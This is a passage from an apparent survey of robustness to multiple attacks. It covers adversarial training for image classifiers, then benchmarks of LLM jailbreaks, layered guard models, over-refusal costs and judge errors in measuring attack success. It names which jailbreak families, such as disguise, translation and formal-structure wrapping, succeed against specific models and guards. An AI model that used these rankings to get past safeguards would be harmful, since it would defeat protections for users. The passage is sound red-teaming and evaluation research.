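MSD has the best union accuracy, by 1.3 points, but learned noise takes half the time and has the highest average accuracy over the three attacks. For every method trained on several attacks, union accuracy is almost the same as ℓ∞ accuracy, so nearly every picture that survives the ℓ∞ attack also survives the other two.

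The generator contributes little to the union score. Choosing attacks at random gave 35.0% on its own, adding the consistency penalty with random noise raised the score to 40.6%, and replacing that noise with the generator's learned noise raised it to 41.4%. Extra training pictures helped more, raising the union score to 47.2%.

Madaan and colleagues also tested a spatial attack that they had left out of training. Against it, the learned-noise network kept 52.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly less than the 54.3% of the maximum strategy. When they added the spatial attack to training, accuracy rose to 68.9%. Training on three ℓp bounds therefore gave some protection against the spatial attack, but much less than training on the attack itself.

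Progress on the same three bounds has continued. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several sub-networks, called experts, and chooses among them for each input. Its union accuracy is about three points higher than MSD's on CIFAR-100 and nearly four points higher on ImageNet-100. It was also more accurate than MSD and a second baseline on unattacked pictures and under each attack separately. *S2O* adds a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing method for training on several norms.

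Published figures with the same name are not always comparable. *Generalist++* (2025) defines its "union robustness" as the average of the AutoAttack accuracies under ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The true union, which counts only the inputs classified correctly under both, could be much lower.

### Training on perceived difference

Instead of listing attacks, a defender can try to train on every change that people would barely notice. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, do this with the LPIPS distance:

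min over θ of the average, across the data, of [ max over x′ with LPIPS(x, x′) ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Perceptual adversarial training uses LPIPS because it gives similar distances to different kinds of image change that are equally visible. Slightly bending an image can alter many pixel values a lot, so an ℓ2 bound wide enough to include the bend would also include very heavy noise. In a study with about 14,000 human judgements, an attack's average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change.

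Laidlaw and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255, ℓ2 changes up to 1, StAdv and ReColor. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Trained on | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | StAdv | ReColor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 1.0 |
| StAdv | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| All four, random choice | 85.2 | 22.0 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 46.9 | 0.7 |
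| All four, maximum | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 21.4 |
| LPIPS changes | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 27.8 |

The LPIPS-trained network had the best union accuracy without training on any of the four attacks, and it took a quarter as long as the maximum strategy. It also did better against StAdv than the network trained on StAdv. But compared with ℓ∞ training, it lost about 15 points of clean accuracy and 20 points of accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

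On ImageNet-100, with JPEG as a fifth attack, perceptual training reached a union accuracy of 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for training on ℓ2 changes and 0.5% for training on ℓ∞ changes.

The 0.7% result for random choice is probably not typical. Dai and colleagues (2025) later obtained 30.76% by choosing at random among the same four attack types, although they used a larger network and a weaker ℓ2 attack, and took their result from the best stage of training.

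Perceptual training falls far short of protecting against all the changes it targets. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack under an LPIPS limit left the best CIFAR-10 network with 9.8% accuracy and the best ImageNet-100 network with 2.4%. The union scores above exclude this attack.

### Making the output less sensitive

Variation regularisation is the work of Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, who presented it in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022). It keeps ordinary adversarial training on one attack and adds this penalty to the loss:

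λ × average over images of [ max over allowed x′ and x″ of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂ ]

Here h(x) is the list of scores the network gives to the classes, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies even when the network already labels both altered versions of a picture correctly.

For a ResNet-18 trained on ℓ2 changes to CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy over the union of all the tested attacks from 0.33% to 9.25% but lowered clean accuracy from 88.49% to 85.75%.

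The 2025 paper repeats the test with a larger network and 12 attacks, including the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA. Union accuracy rose from 0.10% to 5.40%, and accuracy under StAdv rose from 0.79% to 13.41%. A similar penalty on random noise, which needs no attack, raised union accuracy slightly more, to 6.23%, but lowered accuracy under the ℓ2 attack used in training. Despite these large relative gains, at least one attack still succeeds on about 19 of every 20 pictures.

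A theorem in the same paper helps to explain both the gain and its limits. Apart from a small term for sampling error, the difference between a network's losses under two attacks is at most

M × average over images of [ largest score shift under attack 1 + largest score shift under attack 2 ]

where M limits how quickly the loss can change with the scores. Penalising the shift under a known attack directly reduces only one of the two terms. If an unforeseen attack can still move the scores a long way, the bound allows a large difference.

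### Adding attacks as they appear

A defender who learns of a new attack after releasing a model can retrain the model on that attack. In continual robust training, the defender first trains on the known attacks and then briefly fine-tunes the model each time a new one appears. The formal goal allows a fairly high error while an attack is new, but after a fixed grace period the model's union error over all known attacks must fall below a stricter limit.

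Simple fine-tuning on new attacks does not protect a network against all of them, because the network loses its earlier protection. Dai and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on ℓ2 changes for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs on each new attack in turn. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Latest training attack | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
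| ℓ2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| StAdv | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| ReColor | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |

Training the network to resist StAdv lowered its accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by 24 points. Training on ℓ∞ then restored the ℓ2 protection but removed most of the protection against StAdv. After all four stages, the union accuracy was 2.5%, although the network had trained on every attack in the test.

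Two changes helped. The researchers mixed old attacks into the fine-tuning, choosing those with a higher error more often. They also penalised the distance between the scores for an original picture and its attacked version. With both changes, final union accuracy was 34.92%.

Training from scratch with the maximum strategy gave a slightly higher union accuracy, 37.44%, but took 61 hours, compared with 27 for the whole continual training sequence. The sequence had a higher average accuracy over the four attacks, 58.85% against 54.18%. On CIFAR-100 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch did better. Continual training is therefore mainly a faster way to repair a model, which remains exposed to a new attack until someone has found and described it.

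### Proofs that cover several norms

All the accuracies above were measured using attacks, so a stronger attack could lower them. A certified defence provides a mathematical proof, for each picture it certifies, that no change within the bound alters the model's answer. The share of pictures that are both certified and correctly labelled is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

A proof that a model resists attacks under one norm covers only small changes under the others. On CIFAR-10, a proof for ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 also covers ℓ1 changes up to 0.5, because the ℓ2 size of a change is never larger than its ℓ1 size. It covers ℓ∞ changes up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255. Both limits are far below those in common use, so a defender needs to train for several norms to certify robustness at useful limits under each.

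*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) uses a method called CURE to train networks for certified robustness against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes and their union. The paper reports that these networks generalise better across norms than networks certified for ℓ2 or ℓ∞ alone.

Tramèr and Boneh suggested certified training to avoid gradient masking, since a proof does not depend on an attack finding the right direction. They also warned that proven accuracy is usually much lower than accuracy under attack, and that covering several kinds of change would probably widen the gap. A proof for three separate norms doesn't cover bending, recolouring or two kinds of permitted change combined in one picture.

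### Is the trade-off a law or a limit of present methods?

In Tramèr and Boneh's simple task, with the stated attack limits, protection against one attack always fails to carry over to the other. Some researchers think this also applies to real pictures. Wang and colleagues, for example, call mutually exclusive perturbations a "fundamental limitation" of training on many attacks.

Their own measurements are more mixed. They took an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, fine-tuned it for three epochs on one attack at a time and measured the effect on its robustness to all the others. Training on ℓp attacks improved robustness to most of the attacks that change visible properties such as colour, but training on most of those attacks reduced ℓp robustness. The improvement should not have occurred if each pair of attacks were exclusive.

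The main argument that the trade-off between attacks is unavoidable is that no method has removed it. Better training usually improves the balance between attacks, but it still lowers accuracy on clean pictures or under at least one attack. The results for the networks in the CIFAR-10 experiments also depend on real differences between attacks, since a feature that resists noise may not resist bending of the picture.

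The failure may be a limit of present methods, because real pictures attacked at the usual strengths seldom meet one of the theorem's assumptions. The proof needs attacked examples from the two classes to become indistinguishable, but people can still label most attacked pictures. ImageNet-UA's raters were right about roughly 91% of the attacked pictures they saw, so most of those pictures kept enough information to identify them. This does not prove that a fully robust classifier exists, because nobody had optimised the changes to fool people. Tramèr and Boneh themselves say that the theorem's simple distributions need not be evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

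Training results also suggest room for improvement. On the same CIFAR-10 task, a better search during training raised union accuracy from 40.6% to 47.0%. The MSD network was more accurate under ℓ2 attacks than the network trained only on ℓ2 (64.3% compared with 61.6%), and only 2.7 points less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks than the ℓ∞-trained network.

More data may help too. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training pictures under both the average and maximum strategies, so much of their error came from failing to generalise to new pictures. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that, in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, robust error under combined ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks fell as the number of training examples or the signal strength increased.

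For ℓp changes at the usual strengths, better training keeps raising the union score, which suggests that the failure comes from present methods rather than a fundamental limit. For bending combined with pixel noise, the gap is wider and there is less evidence. Whatever the pair of attacks, no method can defend against them at high enough strengths, because the altered pictures no longer show which class they came from. Nobody has established how high those strengths are for photographs, so a defender can't tell from a low union score alone how much better another method could do.

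## Do language models show the same gap between average and worst attack?

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 30 jailbreaks against ten language models. The lowest average attack success rate (ASR) for any model was about 9%, but one attack succeeded against that model on 82% of the harmful requests. Language models therefore show a gap between average and worst attack too, although these scores come from a rather different kind of test.

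### What changes when the input is text

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that jailbreaks have no natural ε. A language model should never explain how to build a weapon, whatever the user typed, so almost any input can count as an attack. One exception is a request to repeat harmful text that the user has just pasted in, which produces harmful output without revealing a new weakness. Without a measure of attack strength, testers can't plot a model's results against ε or say that two jailbreaks are equally strong.

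Searching for the worst input is also harder with language models. An image attacker can follow the gradient of the loss, but text consists of separate words, and no formula defines "harmful". Automated attacks therefore often maximise something easier to compute, such as the probability that the answer opens by agreeing to help. In 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that the best attacks often came from human experts. So the highest ASR in a text benchmark is probably further below the true worst case than the equivalent figure for an image classifier.

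Researchers report the raw ASR for the benchmarks in this section. They don't adjust it using a dedicated model's result, and it isn't obvious how they could. A model trained against one jailbreak can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything. Every attack would then look equally easy to resist, and dividing by the dedicated model's result would not correct for differences in difficulty.

The last difference is that each answer has to be judged harmful or harmless, usually by another language model. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that standard judges considerably overestimate attack success compared with human reviewers. Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable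 Objectives* (2025) gives the example of copyrighted text, which some benchmarks treat as forbidden although some models have no explicit training against reproducing it.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) ran 18 attack methods against 33 models in *HarmBench*, an early large comparison. Every attack had a low attack success rate (ASR) on at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack. They also trained a model against one gradient-based attack, but this training helped less against attacks that worked differently.

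### Turning attack papers into tests

A fixed suite of jailbreaks soon goes out of date, because researchers publish new ones faster than benchmark maintainers can add them. Adding one by hand means understanding the paper, rewriting its code for the benchmark and checking that the result still works. Fang and colleagues give this job to AI agents:

1. A planner (Gemini 3 Pro) reads the paper, along with the attack's published code if there is any, and writes a detailed specification.
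2. A coder (Claude Sonnet 4.5) turns the specification into a program in a common format and tests it until it runs.
3. An auditor (GPT-5.1 Codex) compares the program with the specification line by line, without running it. If a part is missing or would change the attack's behaviour, the coder revises the program, up to a fixed number of rounds.
4. The system runs the finished attack on the dataset and model used in the original paper, with the same judge where feasible, and compares the ASR with the published one.

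The first three steps take 28 minutes per attack on average. The agents could consult published code for 22 of the 30 attacks, but had only the paper for the other eight.

The reproduced ASRs differed from the published ones by a mean of 5.7 percentage points in either direction, and six attacks were off by more than ten points. The largest errors were 20 points too high and 16 points too low. Fourteen attacks came out higher than published, fourteen lower and two the same. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out, the reproduced ASRs were on average only 0.26 points higher than the published ones.

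The procedure also slightly favours high results. If an attack falls more than ten points short, a longer-running agent looks for the cause and makes one round of repairs, which the system keeps unless they lower the ASR further. Attacks that come out too high are not corrected. The repairs reduced the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. This raised the mean across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, so the mean deviation without repairs would have been roughly −1.5, which is still small.

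In this kind of benchmark, a faulty reproduction of an attack makes models look safer. One multi-turn attack had an ASR of 100% with the usual planner and 46% with a weaker one. When the agents rebuilt five attacks with and without the published code, the mean ASR was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without, because papers often leave out details such as how to format a prompt or when to try again. In the main set, the eight attacks rebuilt from text alone averaged about 4.5 points below their published ASRs, while the other 22 averaged about two points above.

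Two attacks with the same ASR might work differently, so the researchers also compared four of the programs with the original code by hand. All four kept the core method, with minor differences in settings. An error of five or six points would matter in a close ranking of attacks, but it is small compared with the gaps between the average and worst attacks in the results below.

### Thirty attacks on ten models

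For the main comparison, Fang and colleagues used one set of harmful requests (AdvBench) and one judge (GPT-4o). The attacks use only text and do not need the model's gradients. These are the results for four of the ten models, in per cent. GPT-OSS-120B is a downloadable model from OpenAI, and Qwen3-14B is a smaller one from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Mean ASR over 30 attacks | Highest ASR | Difference |
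|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.8 | 100 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.4 | 100 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5 | 94 | 64.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13 | 82 | 72.9 |

The mean is least informative for the models that appear safest. GPT-3.5 Turbo has an ASR of at least 50% under every attack, so its mean gives a fair idea of what any attacker can expect. GPT-OSS-120B has an ASR of zero under half the attacks and reaches 20% under only five, but the most effective attack gets a harmful answer to about four requests in five. Some of this pattern arises because an ASR can't exceed 100%, so a model with a high mean has little room for a larger worst case.

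Two attacks account for almost half of GPT-OSS-120B's mean. One disguises the request and has the model reconstruct it (82%), and the other presents the request as part of a report (51.1%). The model's mean over the other 28 attacks is about 5%. The two attacks come from 2025 papers, so a suite fixed in 2024 would have missed them and made the model look considerably safer.

GPT-5.1 resisted six attacks completely. Its two highest attack success rates, 94% and 90%, come from two versions of the same method. Counting them separately raises the mean, but the worst case would still be 94% if the suite included only the stronger version. As with images, an average over attacks depends on how many similar attacks the researchers included.

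In the terms used for image classifiers, the worst-attack robustness is 18% for GPT-OSS-120B and 6% for GPT-5.1. Both are higher than the 3.3% upper limit for the best MultiRobustBench model, but this doesn't show that language models are more robust, because the image attacks use the classifier's gradients to find a harmful change for each picture and these jailbreaks don't use gradients.

An attacker who can try several methods on each request would do better still. The union ASR, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds, must be at least 82% for GPT-OSS-120B and 94% for GPT-5.1, but the published rates don't show how much higher it is.

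Other work suggests that the gap can be large. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested 11 attacks on models that read images as well as text. The union ASR was 3.3 times the mean without a defence and 6.8 times the mean with one of the defences. With guard models alone, the best single attack accounted for 53% to 73% of the union. Different versions of the same attack can also succeed on different cases. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two families of attack on three models, and the best single version fell 18 to 33 percentage points short of the union over all the versions tested.

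All ten models in the Jailbreak Foundry grid date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced most of them. The grid is good evidence that a model can have a low mean ASR and a very high worst case, but we can't infer a current model's ASR from it. Fang and colleagues now run a public leaderboard where other researchers can submit attacks, which should help keep the suite current.

### Attacks that work on one model and fail on another

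The attack that reached 94% on GPT-5.1 reached 100% on Qwen3-14B and 0% on GPT-OSS-120B. Another attack ranged from 2% on GPT-OSS-120B to 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The worst attack for one model may therefore not be the worst for the next, so a tester has to run the whole suite again for each model.

But many attacks do transfer between models. Twenty of the 30 had an ASR of at least 50% on six or more of the ten models, and 13 had at least 70% on six or more. The strongest exceeded 90% on eight models. The large differences between models come from attacks that exploit a particular weakness, and from the few models that resist most of the common attacks.

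Fang and colleagues sorted the attacks in two ways to look for patterns. The first was by how the attack packages the request, for example by rewording it, placing it in a story, disguising it, or putting it in a formal structure such as computer code. Formal structures worked best overall, with a mean ASR of 66.0%, and rewording worked worst, with 39.3%. On GPT-5.1, formal structures averaged 65.2% and disguises 26.0%, but on GPT-OSS-120B, formal structures averaged only 2.1%.

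The researchers suggest that commercial assistants must handle code and structured documents reliably, which gives attackers more to exploit, while a research model can refuse such requests more readily. This is plausible but untested. If true, part of GPT-OSS-120B's apparent robustness comes from caution that could also affect harmless requests, an effect the grid does not measure. Only three of the 30 attacks use a formal structure, so adding one more could change these averages a lot.

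The second way to sort attacks is by how they search for a prompt that works. Some write one prompt, some try several independent versions, and some revise the prompt after seeing the model's replies. Revising worked best overall, at 60.3%. GPT-5.1 seemed to be an exception, since trying independent versions averaged 50.9% and revising only 26.8%.

That exception depends on one method, because two of the five attacks that try independent versions are the related pair that scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three average about 23.5%, slightly below the attacks that revise. The grid clearly shows that the effect of an individual attack varies widely between models, but it is much weaker evidence about which general kind of attack a given model is vulnerable to.

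The attacks also have different budgets, because each keeps the settings from its own paper. Some use far more text per request than others. This affects comparisons between attacks, but not comparisons between models under the same attack. An attack may be a model's worst partly because its designers allowed it more attempts.

### Do combined defences close the gaps?

If different attacks get past different safeguards, combining the safeguards should help. Luo and Han tested this with 15 defences at three stages. Input guards check the user's request and can block it. Input modification adds text to the request, such as a reminder to behave responsibly. Output guards check both the request and the model's answer and can block the answer.

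Luo and Han began with 19 attacks, each of which sends a single message and needs access only to the model's reply. The attacks fell into several groups: prompts found by gradient search on another model, fixed templates that dictate the style of the answer, give the model a persona or disguise the request, and prompts written by a language model. After trying them on six undefended models, Luo and Han kept five strong attacks to represent the groups. They dropped the personas, which did worse than a plain harmful request on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

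Next they discarded the defences and combinations that harmed ordinary answers most. They tested the rest with 100 harmful requests on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, because these are easy to jailbreak, which leaves a defence more room to make a difference. The table gives the ASR on GPT-3.5 in per cent, counting a request as jailbroken if any attempt within the attack's query budget succeeds. "Search A" and "Search B" are the two attacks that use prompts found by gradient search. The mean and worst figures are calculated from the five results.

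| Defence | Search A | Search B | Answer style | Disguise | Written by a model | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 94 | 92 | 100 | 95 | 96.2 | 100 |
| Filter for unnatural text (input) | 100 | 2 | 92 | 100 | 96 | 78.0 | 100 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (input) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 59 | 96 | 45.2 | 96 |
| Llama Guard 3 (output) | 4 | 17 | 3 | 97 | 41 | 32.4 | 97 |
| WildGuard (input) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 26 | 72 | 20.6 | 72 |
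| Two input guards | 0 | 14 | 0 | 21 | 50 | 17.0 | 50 |
| Two output guards | 3 | 11 | 2 | 55 | 9 | 16.0 | 55 |
| Both pairs of guards | 3 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 4.8 | 16 |
| Two input guards, a reminder and three output guards | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 2.8 | 7 |

Every defence in the table shows a large gap between the average and worst attack. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier, stops two attacks completely but does nothing against prompts written by a language model. Llama Guard 3 reduces three attacks to 17% or less but barely affects the disguise attack. A paper that tested either guard only against the attacks it handles well could truthfully report excellent protection.

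Combining input and output guards closes most of these gaps. The two input guards let through half of the requests written by a model, and the two output guards let through 55% of the disguised ones. Using all four guards lowers these figures to 4% and 16%. Adding text to the request helps much less. With only the reminder, the disguise attack had an ASR of 98%.

Differences of a few points in the lower rows may not mean much. The two input guards alone stopped search A every time, but the search's ASR rose to 3% when the output guards were added. Since an output guard can only block more answers, this rise must come from the measurement.

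Luo and Han then tried their recommended combinations on two newer small models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench. The largest combination stopped every attack on GPT-5.4 mini. On Gemini, it stopped four of the five attacks, but the disguise attack succeeded on 16.5% of requests.

These results show that an average can be misleading even for a combined defence. A light combination of two input guards reduced the ASRs on Gemini by 84.8% on average, yet the attack written by a model still succeeded on 57% of requests. The average reduction can even be higher on the model where the worst attack succeeds more often. With both pairs of guards, it was 96.1% on Gemini and 92.3% on GPT-5.4 mini, although the worst remaining ASR was 13% on Gemini and 1% on GPT-5.4 mini. The average for GPT-5.4 mini is lower because some attacks hardly worked on it to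 begin with, and reducing an ASR from 2% to 0.5% counts as only a 75% improvement.

The tests leave out the strongest commercial models, on which the attacks had almost no success in pilot runs. Luo and Han also chose the five attacks by their success on undefended models, so an attack designed to get past these guards could do better.

### The cost in refused harmless requests

A guard that blocks more attacks usually also blocks some ordinary users. Luo and Han measured this with 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse too readily. Without added defences, the systems using the two newer models rejected none of them.

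| Defence | Rejected, GPT-5.4 mini (%) | Rejected, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Light combination of two input guards | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Both pairs of guards | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Two input guards, a reminder and three output guards | 7.6 | 8.0 |

The larger combinations therefore rejected about 20 of the 250 prompts, while the light one rejected three. Luo and Han describe these prompts as extreme borderline cases, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card. Most everyday requests are less borderline, so the rejection rate in ordinary use is probably lower. The guards also take time and memory. In their test, the largest combination needed models with 43 billion parameters in total and added about two seconds to each answer, while the two pairs of guards needed 35 billion and added about half a second.

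The harm to normal use can be much greater. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around one model and found that the whole system refused 83% of harmless test prompts. They had expected 60%, based on combining the safeguards' separate refusal rates. The 8% and 83% aren't directly comparable, because Luo and Han had already discarded the most harmful combinations and the two studies used different safeguards and prompts.

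Alotaibi and Ahmed also question how much protection a combination adds. Suppose two safeguards see the same prompt and let through harmful requests with probabilities p₁ and p₂. The probability that both let one through is

p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 20% and they fail independently, only 4% of requests get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 12%. The second safeguard still helps, but much less than someone who multiplied the two rates would expect.

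To look for shared failures, they attacked each of the seven safeguards separately, adapting the attack to the safeguard where they could, and recorded which of 100 harmful requests got through. For comparison, they ran the same attack several times with no safeguard. Requests that succeeded in one unprotected run tended to succeed in the next, with a correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier to get answered. They could not distinguish the correlation between any two safeguards from this level. They therefore found no clear evidence that the safeguards blocked requests that others missed, though the differences in difficulty between requests make it hard to tell how far the safeguards share weaknesses.

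This is consistent with the improvement that Luo and Han measured. Their guards had different weaknesses against five fixed attacks, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed asked whether the same requests remain vulnerable when the attacker can change the prompt for each safeguard. Only one of the seven safeguards, a guard model, did much to stop Alotaibi and Ahmed's first attack, reducing its success rate from 74% to 3%. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, had a 19% success rate against the same guard, despite having only a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget.

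## How much of a worst-case number comes from the way it is measured?

A worst-attack result can be wrong in either direction. An attack that is badly run, or not tuned to the defence, makes the defence look stronger than it is. This is the main error with image classifiers, because a program can score answers reliably by comparing them with known labels. With language models, a defence can also look weaker than it is, because a lenient judge may count harmless answers as successes and chance can push up the highest of many measured success rates. Extra attempts also raise the success rate, but that isn't necessarily an error, since real attackers can try again.

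### Eight attacks scored in three ways

In October 2026, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B). They used 50 AdvBench requests and scored the results in three ways:

- The word check counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
- The classifier, trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, gives each answer a risk score. A score above 0.5 counts as a success.
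- The rubric judge is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, that follows the instructions of an existing test called StrongREJECT. A refusal scores 0. Any other answer gets 1 to 5 for how specific it is and 1 to 5 for how convincing it is, which the researchers rescale to a single score from 0 to 1. Again, a score above 0.5 counts as a success.

The table gives the mean ASR over the three models, in per cent.

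| Attack | Word check | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Refinement by a second model | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Gradient search | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Genetic search | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
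| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranked first under the word check and the classifier, and last under the rubric judge. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna outputs selected for the classifier and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an output contains no refusal phrase, but it doesn't help the attacker.

The worst-attack figure for a single model changes just as much with the scoring method. Llama 2's worst attack is translation under the word check (92%), refinement under the classifier (60%) and the fictional scenario under the rubric judge (30%).

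The rubric judge is probably the most informative of the three, but Nguyen and colleagues did not validate it against human labels. The judge model, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack and guided the refinement attack, so its scores for those two attacks are not independent.

The number and arrangement of attempts also changed the ranking. On Vicuna, under the rubric judge, rewording succeeded on 64% of requests and the fictional scenario on 32%. But rewording ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while the fictional scenario got one answer per request. When the researchers cut rewording to a single search of up to five rounds and allowed the fictional scenario five answers, rewording fell to 16% and the fictional scenario rose to 66%. Rewording also lost four of its five starting points, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its fall came from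 having fewer answers.

Another experiment used no attack and sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times in its original wording, at the software's default level of randomness. In the main test, with one answer per request, none of these unaltered requests had succeeded under any of the three procedures. With 100 answers per request, the ASR was 100% under the word check, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric judge.

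An informal manual review put the success rate at about 42%. The reviewer had no written criteria, so the figure is rough. If it is about right, more than half of the successes counted by the word check were false, and a model that had refused each request once gave a harmful answer to about two in five of them when asked enough times.

Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar with 160 requests from an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks. Repeating each request up to 50 times without a jailbreak, at a high level of randomness, succeeded on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88% with a similar number of attempts. The two tests used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but a jailbreak's ASR needs to be compared with that of plain requests given the same number of attempts.

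Some of those 160 requests were also not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered. Including requests like these raises the ASR without revealing any weakness in the model.

### How a judge's mistakes change the rate

Let a be the true ASR with one attempt per request, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate:

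measured ASR = h · a + f · (1 − a)

Suppose two models each give harmful answers to half the requests. If the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, the measured ASR is 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, yet their measured ASRs differ by 14 points. Testers can correct for this by having people label a sample of answers, using it to estimate how often the judge flags harmful and harmless answers, and then solving for the true share of harmful answers. They need a separate sample for each model and attack, because the judge's error rates can differ.

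Different judges can make very different mistakes. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) used three small models as judges and asked each whether an answer complied with the request, yes or no. The measured ASR of one gradient-based attack was 6% with Qwen 3.5, 10% with Ministral 3 and 88% with Gemma 4. The attack also used the judge, so some of the difference may come from the attack itself.

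But the judges also disagreed widely on a fixed set of answers that people had labelled. Qwen missed 74% of the answers that fully met a harmful request, and Ministral missed 82%. Gemma missed only 30%, but it counted 38% of plain refusals as successes. Missing successful attacks makes a defence look better than it is, while counting refusals as successes makes it look worse.

Davis and colleagues propose a different procedure. A model infers the request from the answer alone, and the judge then compares this reconstruction with the original request and several decoys. Measured this way, the same gradient-based attack had success rates between 36% and 48% on the three models. The procedure rarely counts refusals as successes, but it misses many real jailbreaks because it couldn't recover the request from about 40% of the full answers.

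*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a comparison of six common judging methods on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best method, JADES, breaks a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Its judgements matched the human labels for 92.3% of answers in one set and 95.2% in the other.

A JailbreakBench method that asks for a single overall verdict was 85.5% accurate on the second set, compared with 78% for simply calling every answer a failure. More than a third of the answers it counted as successes were actually failures.

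*A Coin Flip for Safety* is much more pessimistic. Its audit used 6,642 human labels and found that four judges did little better than guessing. However, people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. The result therefore means that flagged answers, which are the ones the ASR counts, need checking, but not that judges are wrong about half of all answers.

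The more attempts a test makes, the more likely the judge is to mistake a failure for a success. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K answers follows the formula given earlier for real successes, with the judge's false-positive rate f in place of p. With f at 1% and 50 answers per request, Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a test would count about 39.5% of requests as jailbroken even if every attempt had failed. JADES wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failures in Mu's first set as successes. At that rate, a test with ten answers per request would count 45% of requests as jailbroken even if every attempt had failed. The true figures would be lower, because a judge probably repeats its mistakes on similar answers.

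The same thing happens when testers combine attacks. With 30 attacks and one answer from each, a 1% error rate would produce a union ASR of 26% with no real successes. Worst-attack scores have a related problem, because choosing the highest rate favours attacks whose outputs fool the judge. In one comparison from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest ASR can sample up to 10,000 answers per request. It had the lowest ASR after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people confirmed. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first.

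### How success grows with the number of attempts

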